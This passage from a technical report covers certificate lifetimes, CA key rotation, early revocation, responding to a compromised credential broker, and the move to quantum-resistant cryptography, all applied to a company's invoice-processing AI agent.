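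The ballot gives several other reasons. Certificates that a CA issued by mistake expire sooner. Revocation services are often slow or unavailable, whereas clients enforce expiry dates reliably. If researchers find a weakness in a signature algorithm, the certificates that use it will expire within weeks. The Forum also expects the change to encourage automation, though it calls this a side benefit. Its rules have always required CAs to revoke some faulty certificates within 24 hours, so in theory every customer should already be able to replace a certificate in a day.

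The strongest objection to shorter lifetimes is the extra work for companies that still replace certificates by hand. A company with 300 certificates needs about 275 replacements a year if they last 398 days, and at least 2,330 if they last 47. Some older equipment can't renew certificates automatically. Automation also creates new secrets, because software that proves control of a domain often needs a credential for the company's DNS settings. Someone who steals that credential can obtain certificates for the domain.

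The security benefit is also uneven. A 47-day limit does a lot to reduce outdated information in certificates, but a thief who steals a key still has about 35 days on average to use it if the company renews each certificate halfway through its life. The Forum concedes that nobody can predict all the effects of the change. It spread the steps over several years partly so that it could alter the schedule if serious problems appear.

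The schedule doesn't cover the invoice agent's certificate, because the Forum's rules apply only to certificates that authenticate servers on the public Internet, and the buyer's private CA issues this one to a client. The buyer could make it last an hour or ten years. The schedule does apply to the payments agent if its server uses a public certificate. A harness that accepts only one exact server certificate would then fail each time the certificate is replaced, while one that checks the CA and the name would keep working.

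### Outages from expired certificates

Large companies have lost important services to expired certificates. In December 2018, millions of O2 customers in Britain lost mobile data, and Ericsson traced the fault to an expired certificate in its network software. Microsoft also blamed an expired certificate when Teams, its workplace chat service, failed in February 2020. These cases show how much damage an expired certificate can do, but not how often such failures happen. Most estimates of that come from surveys by companies that sell certificate-management software. These companies benefit from high numbers, and their respondents may not be typical, so the survey results are a poor guide to the probability of an outage.

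The certificates most likely to be forgotten in an agent system are those above the agents' own in the certificate chain. Linkerd's *Automatic mTLS* calls replacing the trust anchor by hand "a non-trivial task", and the default anchor expires after 365 days. Buoyant's *Let Your Trust Anchor Rotate Itself* (2026) warns that every connection in the mesh fails when the anchor expires. Buoyant sells a tool that prevents this, but the warning follows from how certificate checks work, since every chain ends at the anchor.

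Frequent renewal makes faults easier to find. If an engineer breaks the renewal process at noon, agents with one-hour certificates begin to fail at 12:30, when the engineer probably remembers the change. With a one-year certificate, the fault may stay hidden for months. But frequent renewal also means the company can't do without the CA for even half a day.

The 30 minutes in the table slightly overstate the time available for a repair with SPIRE. When a node program can't reach the server, it waits longer after each failed attempt, up to about four minutes by default. An agent may therefore go several minutes without a new certificate after the server is back, which leaves about 26 minutes for the repair.

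An outage of more than an hour is harder to recover from because the node program's own certificate also expires after an hour by default. The node program then has to prove again which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator has to clear the machine's old record first, since the machine's identity document normally works only once. With hundreds of hosts, this could take longer than the original repair.

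Federation adds another certificate that can expire. If the buyer publishes its trust bundle at a web address with a public certificate and lets that certificate lapse, the payments company's software can't fetch updates. With SPIRE's 24-hour CA certificates, that software will start to reject the invoice agent within about a day, even though the agent's own certificate is still valid. The buyer can allow more time to fix the problem by placing a longer-lived root CA above SPIRE's.

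Monitoring can catch most of these problems in time. Istio, for example, reports the number of seconds before a certificate chain expires. An alert should depend on the renewal schedule, because a fixed 30-day warning makes no sense for a certificate that lasts an hour. If the agent normally renews with 30 minutes left, a certificate with 25 minutes left is overdue for renewal.

### Choosing a lifetime for the invoice agent

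The buyer can choose a lifetime in seven steps. The figures for its repair time and payment limit are examples.

1. Estimate the longest CA outage the agent must survive. The buyer's engineers need 20 minutes to restore the SPIRE server from a backup. Adding four minutes for the node program's next attempt gives 24 minutes. With renewal at half the lifetime, the certificate must last at least 24/(1 − 1/2) = 48 minutes.
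2. Decide what happens in a longer outage. If the server fails at 18:00 and nobody repairs it until 8:00, the agent would need a 28-hour certificate to keep working. But most invoices can wait until morning, so the buyer accepts the interruption. If it couldn't, a second SPIRE server would be better than a longer lifetime, because it wouldn't give a thief more time.
3. Work out what a thief could do before the certificate expires. The payments company allows the agent $10,000 a day, and a thief could request that much in a few minutes. Reducing the lifetime from an hour to five minutes would therefore prevent little of the loss. A 24-hour certificate is worse than a one-hour certificate, because most thefts would give the thief a second day's limit too.
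4. Compare the lifetime with the time to detection. The buyer reviews payments every morning, so it would usually discover a theft long after a one-hour certificate had expired. It doesn't need to revoke individual certificates, but it does agree with the payments company on a phone number for blocking the agent's name.
5. Check the load and the clocks. One agent with a one-hour certificate needs 48 certificates a day, which is trivial for the server. Both companies synchronise their clocks and set an alert for differences of more than a minute.
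6. Limit everything that depends on the certificate. The payments company closes connections when the certificate expires and issues no ticket that lasts longer. The harness requests a new access token with each new certificate if the token is bound to it.
7. Test the result. During working hours, an engineer stops the SPIRE server for 20 minutes and checks that payments continue. The engineer also keeps a test connection open past the certificate's end date to confirm that the payments company closes it.

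The buyer chooses SPIRE's default of one hour, with renewal after 30 minutes. Another company could follow the same steps and choose 24 hours, particularly if its agents run overnight in a warehouse or hospital where work can't stop and nobody is on call to restore the CA.

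## Rotating and revoking the keys that must last longer

The invoice agent's certificate can expire after an hour because SPIRE replaces it automatically and the buyer's partners don't store a copy. Other keys have to last for months or years because partners may store the matching public key, old data may depend on the key, or a vendor may issue replacements only by hand.

### What theft allows and what replacement disturbs

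If the buyer places a root CA above SPIRE's CA, SPIRE's CA becomes an intermediate. The root key signs SPIRE's CA certificate, and SPIRE signs the agents' certificates.

| Key | What a thief could do | What replacement disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| CA root key | Certify any program under any name in the buyer's trust domain | Every partner has to install a new root certificate |
| Intermediate CA key | The same, until the intermediate's certificate expires | Very little |
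| Token-signing key | Issue access tokens in Maria's name | Services reject new tokens until they fetch the new public key |
| Key-encryption key | Decrypt the data keys and, with a copy of the encrypted files, the weights | The key-management service has to re-encrypt every data key, including those in backups |
| Accounting API key in the broker | Use the accounting service as the buyer from any computer | Calls fail if the old key stops working before the broker has the new one |

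The intermediate key is easy to replace because an agent sends the intermediate certificate along with its own in the handshake. Partners store only the root certificate, so SPIRE can change the intermediate key daily without notifying them.

A thief with a CA key can also sign false revocation lists, as NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) points out.

### Cryptoperiods

A key's cryptoperiod is the time during which its owner allows its use. The usual reference is NIST's guide SP 800-57. Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* still lists Revision 5, from 2020, as the current version. The advice here comes from the draft of *NIST SP 800-57 Part 1 Revision 6* (Barker and Barker, 2025), which was open for comment until February 2026. The draft adds quantum-resistant algorithms and discusses keys for storage separately from keys for setting up connections.

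Reasons to shorten a cryptoperiod include many copies of the key, many machines that share it, capable attackers and sensitive data. A longer one can make sense when replacing the key takes a lot of work, such as re-encrypting a very large database. NIST also warns that frequent changes can increase the risk of exposure when people distribute keys by hand, because they can make mistakes.

With approved algorithms, it is usually easier for an attacker to break into a system and copy a key than to break the cryptography. NIST therefore bases its suggested periods mainly on how well owners control access to their keys. A two-year period is riskier than a one-year period mostly because an attacker has an extra year to get the key. NIST calls its figures "rough order-of-magnitude guidelines".

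The time during which a key may protect new data often differs from the time during which someone may still use it to read or check old data. For shared keys, NIST calls these the originator-usage period and the recipient-usage period. Applied to the invoice system, its suggestions look like this:

| Key | May protect or sign new data for | May decrypt or verify for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's private key for TLS | 1 to 2 years | The same period, using the public key |
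| CA or token-signing key | 1 to 3 years | Several years, using the public key |
| Data key for the weights | A limited amount of data | As long as the weights must stay available or confidential |
| Key-encryption key for the weights | A limited number of data keys | As long as anyone needs those data keys |

When the buyer changes its key-encryption key, it immediately stops using the old one to encrypt new data keys. It must keep the old key until it has re-encrypted every data key it still needs; otherwise, a backup from last year may become unreadable.

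Signed payment requests raise a similar issue, because the agent's key may sign for only an hour, but the payments company might need to verify a request in a dispute three years later. The company has to keep the public key and be able to show that the request existed before anyone stole the private key, since a thief could sign a false request and backdate it. NIST suggests using a cryptographic timestamp for this, though the evidence is then only as reliable as the timestamp.

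Renewing a certificate doesn't rotate the key or restart its cryptoperiod if the new certificate contains the same public key. An administrator who renews the root certificate this way every two years is still using the original key.

### Replacing a CA key without an outage

Suppose the buyer's root certificate lasts three years and the buyer replaces the key after two, which leaves a year to deal with problems. Call the old root key A and the new one B:

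1. Distribute the new public key. On day 0, the buyer generates B and adds its certificate to the trust bundle, next to A's. SPIRE's CA certificates still come from A, so nothing changes for the agents.
2. Wait until everyone has it. The payments company's software fetches the bundle every hour, but another partner installs certificates by hand and needs two weeks. The buyer gives a test agent a certificate under B and has it connect to each partner and to the buyer's own services. Any that reject B as unknown still need the update.
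3. Issue from the new key. On day 15, the buyer starts signing SPIRE's CA certificates with B. If something fails, it can go back to A, because everyone still trusts both.
4. Let the old certificates run out. The last SPIRE CA certificate under A expires within 24 hours, and no agent certificate below it lasts longer.
5. Remove the old key. The buyer takes A out of the bundle, asks each partner to confirm that it has done the same, and destroys A's private key.

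Two rules give the earliest safe times:

first use of new key ≥ publication + slowest partner's update time

removal of old key ≥ last use of old key + longest lifetime of a certificate it signed

Here the whole process takes about 16 days. If the root had signed an intermediate certificate that lasted a year, the buyer would have to keep A for another year or replace that intermediate early.

Suppose an engineer skips the first two steps and makes SPIRE issue under B at 9:00. The agents renew every half hour, so about half of them have certificates under B by 9:15 and all by 9:30. The payments company doesn't trust B yet, so it rejects each agent at its first handshake after renewal. Connections opened earlier keep working, which makes the fault look random. Publishing B at that point would fix the connection to the payments company within an hour, but the partner that installs certificates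 by hand might be cut off for two weeks. Switching back to A is faster, although some agents won't recover until their next renewal.

If someone has stolen A, the buyer has to ask each partner to remove it immediately instead of waiting two weeks, because the thief can create valid certificates until partners stop trusting A. The buyer also has to accept an outage wherever B is missing. It can prepare by distributing a spare root's certificate in advance and keeping the spare's private key offline.

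Token-signing keys are rotated in the same five steps, with the longest token lifetime in place of the certificate lifetime. If the accounting service allows two active keys, the buyer creates a second accounting key, loads it into the broker, tests it and deletes the first. If the service allows only one, calls will fail briefly during the change.

### Cutting off an agent early

Suppose the buyer learns at 10:00 that someone has copied the invoice agent's private key. It has five ways to end the thief's access before the certificate's end date, or at least to make sure that access goes no further:

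| Method | Delay in the invoice system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list, which the CA signs and the payments company downloads | Until the next download, which may be a day away | A server with an old list accepts the certificate |
| Online status check, in which the payments company asks the CA about the certificate | Until the next handshake, or until a stored answer expires | If the CA doesn't answer, the server must either accept the risk or refuse a genuine agent |
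| Removal of the agent's name from the payments company's registry | Until the next request, once someone there acts | The genuine agent loses access too |
| Refusal to renew | 30 to 60 minutes, until the current certificate expires | The thief keeps access until then |
| Closing open sessions | Almost none | The thief can reconnect if the certificate still works |

Removing the name is the fastest complete method, provided the server checks the name on every request. If the server checks it only during the handshake, the server also has to close the agent's open sessions and reject the agent's resumption tickets.

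The companies can automate the warning with OpenID's Shared Signals Framework, which Kasselman and colleagues describe. It lets one system notify others of events such as an agent's session becoming invalid. A recipient should then close sessions, discard stored tokens or reduce the agent's privileges. Subscribing is optional, so the buyer needs to check that the payments company has subscribed.

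Refusing to renew is the simplest method because the buyer doesn't need its partners' help. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. The CA/Browser Forum makes a related case for public certificates. Revocation works only if someone reports the problem, the CA acts and the client checks, and the Forum says these steps often don't happen in time. Status checks can also delay a web page, since a browser may have to wait for dozens of answers.

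*Discussion Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) opened the debate before the vote on shorter lifetimes, and in that debate the Greek CA HARICA disputed parts of this case. Its representative, Dimitris Zacharopoulos, agreed that the standard revocation methods work poorly across the whole Internet, but pointed out that browser makers' own systems, built from revocation lists, protect users within hours. He also argued that if a CA checks domains incorrectly, repeating the faulty check every few weeks doesn't fix anything, whereas revocation removes the bad certificates.

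Zacharopoulos compared certificates to passports, which countries let people keep for years even though some people change their names. He wanted to know how many domains change hands each year before imposing the burden on everyone. He also warned that CAs might have to issue eight times as many certificates. HARICA supported a limit of 100 days and opposed one of 47 days, but it voted for the final ballot.

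His objections are stronger for 47-day certificates than for one-hour ones. If a single agent key is copied, the buyer can usually rely on expiry, with its arrangement to have the agent's name blocked by phone as a backup. It cannot rely on expiry for a root key or a static API key.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

Many owners never cancel a leaked key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that when the company retested secrets from public code, 77% of those found in 2025 were still valid, as were 70% of those from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022.

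GitGuardian had also tested the 2022 group a year earlier, when nearly 70% of the secrets were still valid. So only about one in twelve of those stopped working during 2025. If that rate continued, half of the secrets that still work would remain valid more than seven years later. Owners who don't replace a leaked key soon apparently tend not to replace it at all.

These figures cover only secrets that GitGuardian can test. It has no test for 46% of the critical secrets it finds, including many passwords and private keys. Some of the valid keys may belong to abandoned projects where nobody has much to lose. GitGuardian sells secret-detection tools, but its explanation is plausible: teams fear that replacing a key will break a production system because they don't know which programs use it.

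Scheduled rotation limits how long a leaked key works when nobody notices the leak. If the buyer replaces the accounting key every 90 days and a copy leaks at a random moment, the copy works for 45 days on average and never for more than 90. Rotation helps most against old copies, such as a key in a forgotten backup or in an archive of stolen data that criminals resell months later.

Rotation helps much less against a thief who uses the key within minutes, or an intruder who stays in the broker and reads each new key. It also does not fix the cause of the leak, so a tool that prints the key to a log will print the next one too.

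Scheduled rotation is therefore worthwhile if software does it, and a broker makes that easier because only one program needs the new key. If an engineer must copy keys by hand, the risk of mistakes may outweigh the benefit of a tight schedule. The buyer should at least practise replacing the key so that it can act quickly after a known leak. It can also ask the accounting service to report attempts to use retired keys, since an attempt from an unfamiliar address would reveal an unnoticed leak.

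### A compromised broker

At 14:10 on a Tuesday, the buyer's monitoring system reports that the credential broker has connected to an unknown server. According to the logs, an intruder has been reading the broker's memory since at least 13:20. The broker holds the accounting key, the long-lived mailbox credential it uses to mint tokens, the CA key for intercepting TLS, and its own certificate and private key. It doesn't hold the key the agent uses with the payments company, and it can't access the model weights.

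The buyer responds in this order:

1. Stop issuance (14:10). Engineers pause the invoice agent, disconnect the broker and delete its SPIRE registration entry so that it gets no new certificates. They keep its disk and memory for the investigation. They also ask the payments company to hold the agent's pending payments, because the intruder may have used the accounting key to change a supplier's bank details.
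2. Revoke (14:20). They delete the accounting key at the accounting service, then revoke the mailbox credential and the tokens minted from it. They remove the broker's CA from the harness's trusted list, since a thief with that CA's key could impersonate any website to the harness. They also block the broker's name at every service that accepts its certificate, and close its open sessions.
3. Rotate (15:00). They build a new broker on a clean host, with a new identity and a new CA. Only then do they create a new accounting key, this time with read-only access, and a new mailbox credential.
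4. Check (16:00). They try the old key and tokens and confirm that the services reject them. They then search the services' logs for changed bank details and for any users, mail-forwarding rules or additional API keys that the intruder created.

The agent can restart once these checks are complete. The payments company should release the held payments only after someone has compared each account number with a supplier list from before the intrusion. If the buyer can't determine when the intruder got in, it should search the logs back to the last time it knows the broker was clean.

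Stopping the broker does not cancel the tokens it has already issued. OpenAI warns that stopping work and revoking authority are separate operations, and that revoking a credential doesn't end work already under way. Unless someone revokes it, a mailbox token issued at 14:09 with a 15-minute lifetime would work until 14:24, even though the broker went offline at 14:10.

Rotating too early would give the intruder the new keys. Revoking early also causes disruption, because deleting the accounting key stops every other program that uses it. The buyer can avoid most of this disruption by giving each program its own key.

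NIST allows the owner of a compromised key to use it only to decrypt or verify material it already protects, and only under controlled conditions. If the intruder had taken the key that encrypts the broker's stored credentials, engineers could use it once more to list the credentials they need to replace.

OpenAI recommends practising the response before giving agents broad autonomy. A drill might reveal that the only person who can delete the accounting key is on holiday.

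### Moving to quantum-resistant algorithms

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most certificates, signatures and TLS key exchanges use. Nobody has built one yet. According to National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*, Google and others say one could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s.

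NIST published the first three replacement standards in August 2024. ML-KEM establishes shared keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA create signatures. In October 2026, NIST published a transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Shared-key encryption such as AES can mostly stay. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST expects its approved methods with at least 128 bits of security to remain strong enough.

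Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) gives the US dates below. The British date comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

| Date | Change | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2030 | Support for TLS 1.3 | US federal agencies |
| 31 December 2030 | Quantum-resistant key establishment | High-priority US federal systems |
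| After 2030 | NIST deprecates the vulnerable algorithms, so users must assess and accept the risk | Users of NIST standards |
| 1 January 2031 | Highest-priority changes complete | UK organisations with valuable data or critical or complex systems, as advice |
| 31 December 2031 | Quantum-resistant signatures | High-priority US federal systems |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows the vulnerable algorithms | Users of NIST standards |

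Larger keys don't postpone the 2030 date, because NIST's final plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). The plan also confirms that products with hybrid key exchange can be officially validated. Hybrid key exchange combines an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

The federal deadlines don't bind the buyer, but they will affect what its suppliers sell. For public certificates, the CA/Browser Forum's ballot sets no date for quantum-resistant signatures. Zacharopoulos agreed in principle with the Forum's argument that shorter certificate lifetimes speed up a change of algorithm, but replied that libraries and other software must support the new algorithm first.

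Encrypted data needs attention before signatures do, because an attacker can record it now and decrypt it later. Let *m* be the years until the buyer finishes the change, *s* the years for which the data must stay secret after that, and *q* the years until a capable quantum computer exists. The last data sent under the old method is at risk if:

*m* + *s* > *q*

If the buyer finishes at the end of 2030 and its weights stay valuable for five more years, a capable quantum computer built before the end of 2035 would put those weights at risk.

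AES keeps the encrypted weight files fairly safe. The weak point is key release, when the key broker encrypts the data keys with the confidential VM's temporary public key. If that step uses elliptic curves, someone who records it and copies the encrypted files could eventually recover the weights. The buyer should therefore move key release and weight transfers to hybrid key exchange first. Newer models may make the weights worth little by 2035, but the buyer can't count on that for a trade secret.

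Recorded TLS traffic also contains invoices, bank details and the accounting key, which is sent in every request to the accounting service. Rotation is enough to protect the key, because a retired key is useless to someone who decrypts the traffic years later. The invoices and bank details need the new quantum-resistant key exchange. The NCSC advises organisations to adopt its recommended quantum-resistant settings for TLS now.

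Moving the agent's hourly certificate to a new signature algorithm is less urgent, because its signature only has to resist forgery during the handshake. Forging it in 2035 wouldn't give an attacker access to a connection that closed in 2026. Once SPIRE and the partners' software support a new algorithm, the agents can switch at their next renewal.

The buyer can't leave the certificates until last if its partners are slow to update, though. The White House budget office's memo *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (OMB, 2026) tells agencies to include certificate-based access control in their priority plans, along with data that will still be sensitive in 2030. An attacker with a working quantum computer could compute a root CA's private key from its public certificate and then impersonate any agent. The buyer therefore needs to replace root keys much earlier than it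 would if it only had hourly certificates to replace, and replacing the attestation keys that manufacturers fuse into chips may require new hardware.
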